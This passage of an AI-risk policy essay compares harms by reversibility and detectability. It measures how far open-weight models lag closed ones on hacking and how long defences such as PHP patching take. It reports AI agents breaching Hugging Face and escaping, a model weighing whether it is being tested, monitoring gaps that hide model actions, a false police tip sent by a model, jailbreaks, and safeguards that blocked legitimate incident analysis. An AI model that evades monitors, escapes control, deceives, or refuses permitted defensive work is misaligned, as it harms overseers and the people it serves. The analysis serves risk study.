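5. Can the developer withdraw the model? This helps only if the harm still depends on the model.

| Harm | Survivable? | Reversible? | Spreads faster than the response? | Noticed? | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and persuasion | Yes. Most victims lose money | Partly. Banks can refund money, but nobody can easily undo a changed vote | Rarely. Each deception does limited harm | Fraud usually, because victims complain. Persuasion often not | Yes |
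| Ordinary cyberattacks | Yes | Mostly. Victims can restore systems but can't recall stolen data | Sometimes. Malicious software can copy itself | Usually, though perhaps late | Yes |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes, though people may die | Partly. Engineers can restore service, but not lives | Sometimes. One failure can bring down connected systems | The failure at once, its cause perhaps not | Yes, but attackers may keep the access they have gained |
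| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps not for millions of people | No | Yes, if it passes easily between people | Late, if people spread it before they feel ill | Yes, but the pathogen no longer needs the model |
| Theft or open release of weights | Yes. Copying a file hurts nobody directly | No | Yes. Copies can multiply within hours | Release at once, theft perhaps never | No |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Depends on what the system can do | Only while people can find and stop every copy | Possibly. Software works faster than people | Perhaps not, if the system hides its actions | Only while the developer controls every copy |

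These judgments are rough, and all but the one on weights assume that the model runs only on its developer's computers. Once the weights get out, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so every harm that depends on it becomes harder to stop.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July fits the row on ordinary cyberattacks. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the attacker stole cloud and other internal credentials, but that the company saw no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but when the company tried to analyse the attack, the leading models' safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore also slow the response to an attack.

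Cyberattacks may also become harder to deal with after they first occur. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes attackers who use AI to work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei warned the same month that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, the tolerable delay for some cyberattacks will soon be much shorter.

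People can notice a failure at once and still be wrong about its cause. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin was 98 percent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug. During a real attack, people might just as easily blame a router and lose days.

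Loss of control is the hardest harm to notice, because the system may behave differently when people are checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. It did so most often in situations relevant to loss of control, such as those where a model might resist being shut down.

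### Why nobody can take back released weights

If someone misuses a hosted model, the developer can block the account, tighten the filters or switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic took 90 minutes to shut out the contractors who had got unfiltered access to Mythos Preview. If the weights are public, the developer can delete only its own copy. Websites can remove theirs, which would stop some casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them, pass them on and run the model on their own or rented computers without contacting the developer.

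A downloaded model works without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, but the new owner can remove it with cheap fine-tuning. The developer also can't force anyone to install a correction.

A model can become more dangerous after its weights are released, because people keep inventing better tools and prompts for it. If a developer hosts the model instead, it can repeat its tests when better tools appear and restrict the model if the results call for it. Before releasing weights, a developer has to guess what other people will be able to do with the model over several years.

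Scientific results pose a similar problem. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus with a mortality rate of 100 percent, or 50 percent among vaccinated mice. The researchers soon published their work. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such dangerous information.

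The damage from a release is limited partly because the weights stay the same while defences improve. A model that can break into most systems today may break into few in five years. Defenders also benefit from models that nobody can withdraw, as Hugging Face did. But these limits help little if the model helps with a weapon for which no good defence exists.

### Risks that allow no trial and error

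Bostrom also argued that some risks allow no trial and error. He classifies risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to manage dangers such as car accidents, epidemics and wars by living through them. With an existential risk, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

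He expects them to do this badly because their institutions and fears developed in response to disasters that left survivors. Prevention also benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each country or company is tempted to leave the cost to others.

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because decisions have to rest on what people know at the time. Nobody could safely check for this danger by detonating the bomb. Dangerous capability evaluations partly solve this problem for AI by testing whether a model can do a harmless task about as hard as causing the disaster, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

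Strictly, the argument covers only the worst cases in the table, such as losing control of an extremely capable system. Bostrom lists the black plague among the disasters that did not significantly affect humanity's long-term fate, and the same might be true of an engineered pandemic. This limit makes little practical difference, since nobody would accept a policy of waiting for the first engineered pandemic.

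A commentary published by the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) holds that people are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate humanity, nor too weak to recover from the errors that science and technology normally produce. It compares the argument for guarding against such a catastrophe to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake outweighs a low probability. This is a fair objection to preparing for every far-fetched danger. But humanity's record of recovery is weak evidence that it will always recover, because nobody would be left to record the exception.

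Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the no-trial-and-error argument to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues for halting the development of the most advanced AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they think a smaller disaster might make people act in time, but advise against relying on it.

One reason is that the warning may be unclear. An AI far short of superintelligence misbehaves in small or artificial ways, and people get used to each one. A disaster big enough to be unmistakable would probably come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and people could learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say they had to hurry to build better defences.

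Even a clear shock doesn't guarantee a sensible response. Experts could not agree on whether a laboratory leak had started the COVID pandemic. Yet according to Yudkowsky and Soares, research that makes viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a good response to a disaster have to prepare it beforehand.

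They also doubt that AI companies understand their systems well enough to learn from failures. When an AI misbehaves, they argue, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. By contrast, after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes, and six of the agency's seven later moon-landing missions succeeded.

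### Do smaller failures come first?

Defenders of if-then commitments can reply that small failures usually precede large ones. Developers will build a model that can break into one company before they build one that can break into thousands. They also run each model many times, so a dangerous tendency is likely to show up in some run before it causes a catastrophe. People can then act on evidence, which is politically much easier than acting on a forecast.

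The response to the break-ins of 2026 partly supports this. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July. Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and disclosed three break-ins eleven days later. On 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. By 28 August, 40 days after discovering the attack, OpenAI had put new security requirements in force and restarted its largest training run.

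These companies acted within weeks, so the reaction is no longer the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares described after earlier signs. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for unauthorised probing, which at least partly explains the behaviour. But another agent escaped on 20 September.

Progress on binding rules was slower. On 30 November, 19 weeks after the discovery, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law to limit the speed of AI development.

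Developers and outsiders also took months to find or disclose some smaller incidents. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and again in June, but the research lab Transluce reported this to the government only on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

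The police site marked the tip as spam, and the attempts in Canada apparently failed, so the delays did little harm. A four-month delay would be much too long if an AI system were copying itself to other computers.

People also disagree about what the Hugging Face break-in showed. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly, and that observers panicked because they believed the industry's claims about how powerful its agents were. On this view, better containment is enough. Amodei treated the same event as a reason to slow down the whole industry. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the attack was new and asks why it influenced the debate when earlier ones had not. If the answer is partly timing and publicity, a company can't count on the next small failure to prompt action.

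The reply is therefore strongest for hacking, where small failures are common and people can usually repair the damage. It is much weaker for pandemics. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may fail several times in private, and the first attempt that anyone notices could be the one that works. If a company discovered that a model's weights had been stolen, it would be too late to protect that model, although the company might guard the next one better.

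### Anthropic's reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic used a similar distinction in its August 2026 risk report. The company's policy, as quoted in *Autonomy Threat Models*, concerns AI systems whose actions could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The deadline for intervening is therefore the irreversible step, even if the catastrophe comes much later.

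*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains Anthropic's argument that, for most reversible threats, a model misbehaving inside the company would probably have to try many times to cause a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and staff could then stop the harm.

If the monitors catch each attempt independently with probability q, the chance that they catch at least one of n attempts is

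1 − (1 − q)^n.

If monitors have a 40 percent chance of catching each attempt (q = 0.4), they would catch at least one of ten independent attempts more than 99 percent of the time. For a reversible threat this may be enough, because staff can undo what the earlier attempts did. If a single successful attempt would cause irreversible harm, the monitors have to catch the first one, and the chance of that is only 40 percent. To be as safe as in the reversible case, the company would need monitors that catch almost every attempt.

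Anthropic's main examples of irreversible threats are a model copying its weights to outside computers and a model running inside the company for a long time without permission. It argues that it would probably deal with either before catastrophic harm resulted. An escaped model might still need computers and money before it could do much damage, which could give staff time to respond, but they would have to find every copy. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent an escape, and rejects its argument that it would probably contain the harm afterwards.

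The calculation for reversible threats also fails if the same monitoring gap hides every attempt. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review. If no monitor is running, q is zero, and the chance of catching a model stays at zero however many times it tries.

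## How much warning does the lag of open-weight models give?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a warning about a dangerous open-weight model has to come before people can download it. Closed models can provide that warning because they have usually reached each level of ability first. A dangerous capability in a closed model suggests what anyone will be able to run in private some months later. An evaluation trigger that fires too late for the closed model's developer may still give banks, hospitals and software companies time to defend themselves against users of the open model.

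### Why closed models come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that only a few developers can afford enough computation to train the most capable models, so these developers generally encounter new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. As chips and algorithms improve, training a model with the same abilities takes less computation, so more developers can do it.

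The argument has two gaps, which its proponents acknowledge. A leading developer that doesn't test rigorously may overlook a dangerous capability until the model is widely available, including to malicious people. Some dangerous capabilities may also appear first in highly specialised models that need little computation.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner bases a policy on this pattern. She separates rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid. Governments can track the most advanced models because few organisations have the computers to train them. But a fixed capability needs less and less computing power over time, and something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the amount of uranium needed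 for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking in the same way, she writes, inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner therefore rejects indefinite attempts to stop such capabilities from spreading. She calls the gap between the leading models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. An adaptation buffer is a period of time, unlike a safety buffer, which is a distance in capability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also recommend adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

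Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any test finds it. She thought the buffer for help with known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. Better forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can delaying the release of open equivalents. She doubts this would be enough if AI advanced very fast and society faced several new threats within a few years.

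### Measurements of the lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the lag at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores on its index, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

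This is a lenient test. If Epoch AI had required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The open models were also eight points behind on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. But four months is the safer figure for planning, because defenders need to be ready by the time an open model might have the capability.

Some lags are also much shorter than the average. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a combined index to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, was only 64 days behind. Its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because it was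 still the best open model. The lag on release day matters more for defenders, since that is when attackers can first download the model.

The lag can also be much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first closed reasoning model, but did not fully catch up.

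### Hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models with those of earlier closed models. It estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a technically minded beginner and others needing an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

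AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks unaided. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on this attack was longer than the headline range. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, which probably made them look slightly less capable than they are.

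AISI tested only hacking, so it draws no conclusions about other capabilities. That caution is reasonable because the lag depends partly on what open developers train their models to do. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that longer and more varied training gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skills. None of these measurements covers help with biological weapons, where a wrong estimate of the lag could do the most damage.

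AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large steps forward in hacking. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models, which could take full control of the target program for 20 of 41 known flaws on average. Kimi K3 could not do so for any, but it did complete the 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts.

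GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their tests. They describe Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview as a head start for trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On this account the head start lasted about five months.

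Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, because it makes Anthropic's own restrictions look wise. Epoch AI's measurement is less alarming. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is around February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Z.ai's own figures suggest that the lag varies even within hacking. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. At turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Nobody had independently verified these results.

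In November the gap looked narrower still in tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks in two simulated company networks, compared with 81 percent for an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use. Vals did not estimate the lag in months, and it tested the models on only two simulated networks.

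### Does a measured lag overstate or understate the warning?

Benchmark scores probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Memorized code can also inflate results on hacking tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this inflates their results as well.

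Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out unreleased closed models, but their lead over open-weight models gives defenders extra time only if developers say what the unreleased models can do.

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. It cannot start until the developer has access to the stronger model, so a limited release like that of Mythos Preview probably slows it. Distillation may also copy some abilities less well than others. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index but much further behind at hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the hacking gap. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to learn from.

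The hardware needed to run a large open model holds back some attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. An attacker who will only run models at home has to wait for a smaller model that is equally good. *Open-weight models* reports Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading ones within a year.

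Attackers willing to rent computers don't have to wait. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison. Epoch AI's researchers spent roughly $1,000 apiece getting GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. So the need for hardware gives useful extra time against an amateur working alone, but very little against an organised group.

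### A capability found in January and announced in March

Suppose a closed lab starts selling a model on 1 January and finds a dangerous capability in it the same day. The lab spends two months confirming the result and deciding what to say, then announces it on 1 March. The open models' lag is counted from 1 January, when the closed model became available.

| Lag | Open model with the same capability | Time left after the announcement |
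|---|---|---|
| 2 months, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 March | None |
| 4 months, Epoch AI's average for early 2026 | 1 May | 2 months |
| 7 months, the top of AISI's range | 1 August | 5 months |

With the average lag of four months, the laboratory's silence has cut the time defenders have to two months. If a government agency then takes a month to check the claim before advising anyone, defenders have one month left. The laboratory could have given software companies the full four months by telling them in confidence in January, as long as the information did not leak to attackers.

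If the laboratory keeps the model to itself until the announcement, a four-month lag would run from 1 March to 1 July, because the measured lags start from public releases. That would give defenders four months' warning, which is probably too generous. An open developer that relies on copying would have to wait for the release, but one that is making progress through its own research would not, and might still get there by 1 May. Defenders should expect between two and four months and plan for two.

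The example also assumes that the laboratory finds the capability at once. If testers need four months to elicit it from a model that is already on sale, an open model may have it by then. Elicitation therefore affects this warning as much as it affects the developer's own.

If a developer offers a hosted version of an open model before publishing the weights, testing that version gives a final, much shorter warning. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Z.ai planned to wait about two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and releasing it. A few days may be enough to persuade a developer to postpone a release, but not to prepare much of a defence.

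### Where there is no warning

The lag gives no protection against the leading model. Hugging Face was the victim of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the lag of open models made no difference. The lag also gives no protection against the risks of AI-driven research, which a company does with its best models. Toner limits her argument to misuse and is much less hopeful that people could adapt to losing control of an AI system smarter than they are.

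There would be no lag, and so no warning, if someone stole the leading model's weights or an open model took the lead. AISI has consistently found closed models to be the best at hacking, but a model could lead in one dangerous skill without leading overall, as the specialised models that Pilz, Heim and Brown mention might. In June, two months after Mythos Preview, the Chinese security company 360 claimed to have matched that model's ability to find flaws by combining AI models with security data and automated tools. Nobody had independently verified the claim, but a company without the best general model could plausibly use this method to move ahead in one area.

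Toner raises the related possibility that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Everyone with a copy could use the technique at once. Testing closed models would then give a warning only if the testers had found the technique first and told people about it.

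## How long do defences outside the companies take to prepare?

After a developer announces a dangerous capability, software companies, hospitals and governments may have only months to prepare before anyone can get it from an open-weight model. In the example of a capability found in January and announced in March, they had two months at the average lag for open-weight models and five at the top of AISI's range. Some defences can be prepared in that time, but most of those that matter for the worst harms take longer.

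Bernardi and colleagues call this preparation societal adaptation. They define it as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, and they group the measures by when they interrupt that harm. People can avoid a harmful use, for example with laws that deter it. They can defend against it, for example by fixing a software flaw before an attack. Or they can remedy it afterwards, for example by restoring a hospital's records from a backup. The paper applies these categories to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Adaptation is a cycle in which society identifies a risk, works out a response and carries it out.

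Deterrence and defence have to be ready before the first misuse. A remedy can come later, but how much later depends on how long a delay is tolerable for that harm. A bank may survive a week without its records, but more than a million people died of COVID before the first vaccine arrived.

### What early access gave defenders

AI companies' clearest attempt to give defenders a head start has been in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Participants could use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software while the model was closed to the public. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits. The project began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). If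 the head start lasted about five months, as Fasano and colleagues' account of GLM-5.3 suggests, the organisations that joined in June had about three.

The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports more than 10,000 serious ones by 22 May. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

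Open-source software, which anyone may use but often only a few people maintain, did much worse. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The gap between findings and fixes has widened since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic's public count had reached 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes, a fix rate of about 0.6 percent. Findings had risen by nearly 12,000 since September, and fixes by 15.

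The 0.6 percent figure is too harsh. It counts only 217 fixes, which cannot include all of Mozilla's 271, so it evidently leaves out much of what partners fixed in their own software. It also divides by thousands of findings that nobody had yet checked or passed on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a breakdown that allows a fairer comparison. Maintainers had received about 5,080 findings, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, and had fixed 217, or 4 percent, which is still very few after seven months.

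Preparation is limited mainly by how quickly people can review possible flaws. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, so it offered maintainers a scanning tool and let them sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to understand why so few fixes had followed.

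VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic claimed. But the number would also be low if defenders had found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project. The available figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one tier with general-purpose models and another with models trained for cybersecurity. Digital Applied (2026) dates a major expansion to 22 June. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that the expansion included Patch the Planet, in which security firms work with the maintainers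 of more than 30 open-source projects. OpenAI seems to have understood the bottleneck, since its *Daybreak* warns that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone".

Nobody has published a measurement of how long Daybreak kept its users ahead. But by November, Vals had found that a DeepSeek model performed almost as well as an OpenAI model reserved for trusted partners, so restricted access probably gives users a lead of months rather than years. The programme's best-documented result is the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web.

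### The PHP flaw

PHP2Shell is the press's name for two flaws in PHP. In October 2026 news reports such as Scripps News' *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* described a single flaw, found by AI, that affected 70 percent of the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* explains that the figure comes from a survey that found PHP on 69.7 percent of websites whose server language is known. Websites are only part of the internet, and some PHP installations were much easier to attack than others.

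The more widely discussed flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while setting up a request. Its clean-up code then uses the half-finished data without checking it. An attacker who causes this at the right moment may be able to run programs on the server without logging in. The other flaw lets old data carry over from one request to the next.

Developers had seen signs of the memory problem in 2024, while following up an outside security audit. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, nobody had shown how to exploit it at the time, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing software or causing other trouble. The developers could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

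On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, one of the firms in Patch the Planet, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The PHP team made fixing it their top priority and released the fix on 21 October, 71 days later. The developers used Claude Mythos and Daybreak's specialised models to check reports and reproduce attacks, but people decided what to change.

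AI mattered most in turning an old weakness into an attack. Wiz, a Google-owned security firm that found another route in August, says one researcher did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* credits AI with less, saying a human at Calif decided where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004.

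Some details of the flaws got out before the repair was released. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the repair, and could not tell how the attacker knew of the flaw. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reconstructs the last day hour by hour. The flaws' reference numbers leaked on 20 October, so the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and a security company released repaired software more than six hours early. Most website owners had less than 19 hours' notice.

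IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 sites running PHP versions for which a ready-made update existed. Two days after the release, 96 percent of sites on managed networks, where the hosting company installs updates, showed a repaired version. On cloud servers, whose owners install their own updates, 13 percent did after two days and 23 percent after two weeks. Across all the sites, 49 percent did after two weeks. These are minimum figures, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing the version number that a scanner sees.

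IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version ran one too old to get an official update. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company Censys that more than half of some 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November, 100 days after Calif's report.

Some owners took their sites down. Dozens of British and Finnish government services went offline, according to KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026), and Australia's cyber agency took down the site where it published its advice. Disconnecting a system takes minutes and needs no preparation, but few hospitals or power companies could stay disconnected for weeks.

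The damage so far has been small. After about three weeks, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the alarm overblown. Later reports were worse, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attackers who used the flaws against security gateways and installed backdoors and destructive tools. With so many servers still exposed, the difficulty of the attack has probably protected more of them than patching has. That protection may not last. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits says it has a reliable, unreleased attack on both of the most common set-ups.

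### Slower defences

Replacing machinery takes far longer than updating a website. A guide to securing industrial systems from NIST, the American standards agency, puts the lifetime of their components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary computers. Owners rarely replace a working controller early, and installing an update may mean stopping a plant. After attackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets in October, IPinfo saw the number of one manufacturer's control panels reachable from the internet in France fall from 1,324 to 131 within about a month, because owners disconnected the panels rather than updating them. Disconnecting works for equipment that staff can adjust by hand, such as a refrigerator.

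Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and refuse the customer. The industry's main consortium has done this voluntarily since 2009, but a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check. In April 2024 the White House published a framework telling recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen. The requirement was due to apply a year later, even though screening was cheap and the methods already existed. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, which left the requirement uncertain.

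Britain authorised the first COVID vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Researchers designed candidates within weeks, and one entered a human trial after about nine weeks. Trials and regulatory review took most of the remaining time, and manufacturing enough doses for the world took much longer. Britain launched the 100 Days Mission during its G7 presidency in 2021, and the vaccine fund CEPI supports it. The mission aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days after the world recognises a new pandemic threat.

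A capability test can show that a model could help someone make a virus, but not which virus, so nobody can begin developing the vaccine until people fall ill. The warning can only help with general preparations, such as factories, trial networks and stocks of masks. Hacking has a milder version of the same problem, since a model's score doesn't show where the flaws are. But defenders with early access can run the model on their own software and get a list of things to repair.

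Laws take longer still, even before anyone has to enforce them. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed that September. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, a year after its introduction and 23 months after SB 1047's. New York's RAISE Act will take effect 22 months after its introduction in March 2025. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later.

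The table compares these times with the two and five months of warning above.

| Defence | Time it took | Ready in 2 months? | Ready in 5 months? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a repair for PHP | 71 days from the working attack | No | Yes | @IT |
| Installing it, on managed sites | 2 days for 96% | Yes | Yes | IPinfo |
| Installing it everywhere | More than half of exposed servers unpatched after 4 weeks | No | Unlikely | Cybernews |
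| Replacing industrial equipment | 10–15 years, if owners wait for it to wear out | No | No | NIST |
| Requiring federally funded buyers to use DNA suppliers that screen | 12 months planned, then ordered revised | No | No | White House framework and order |
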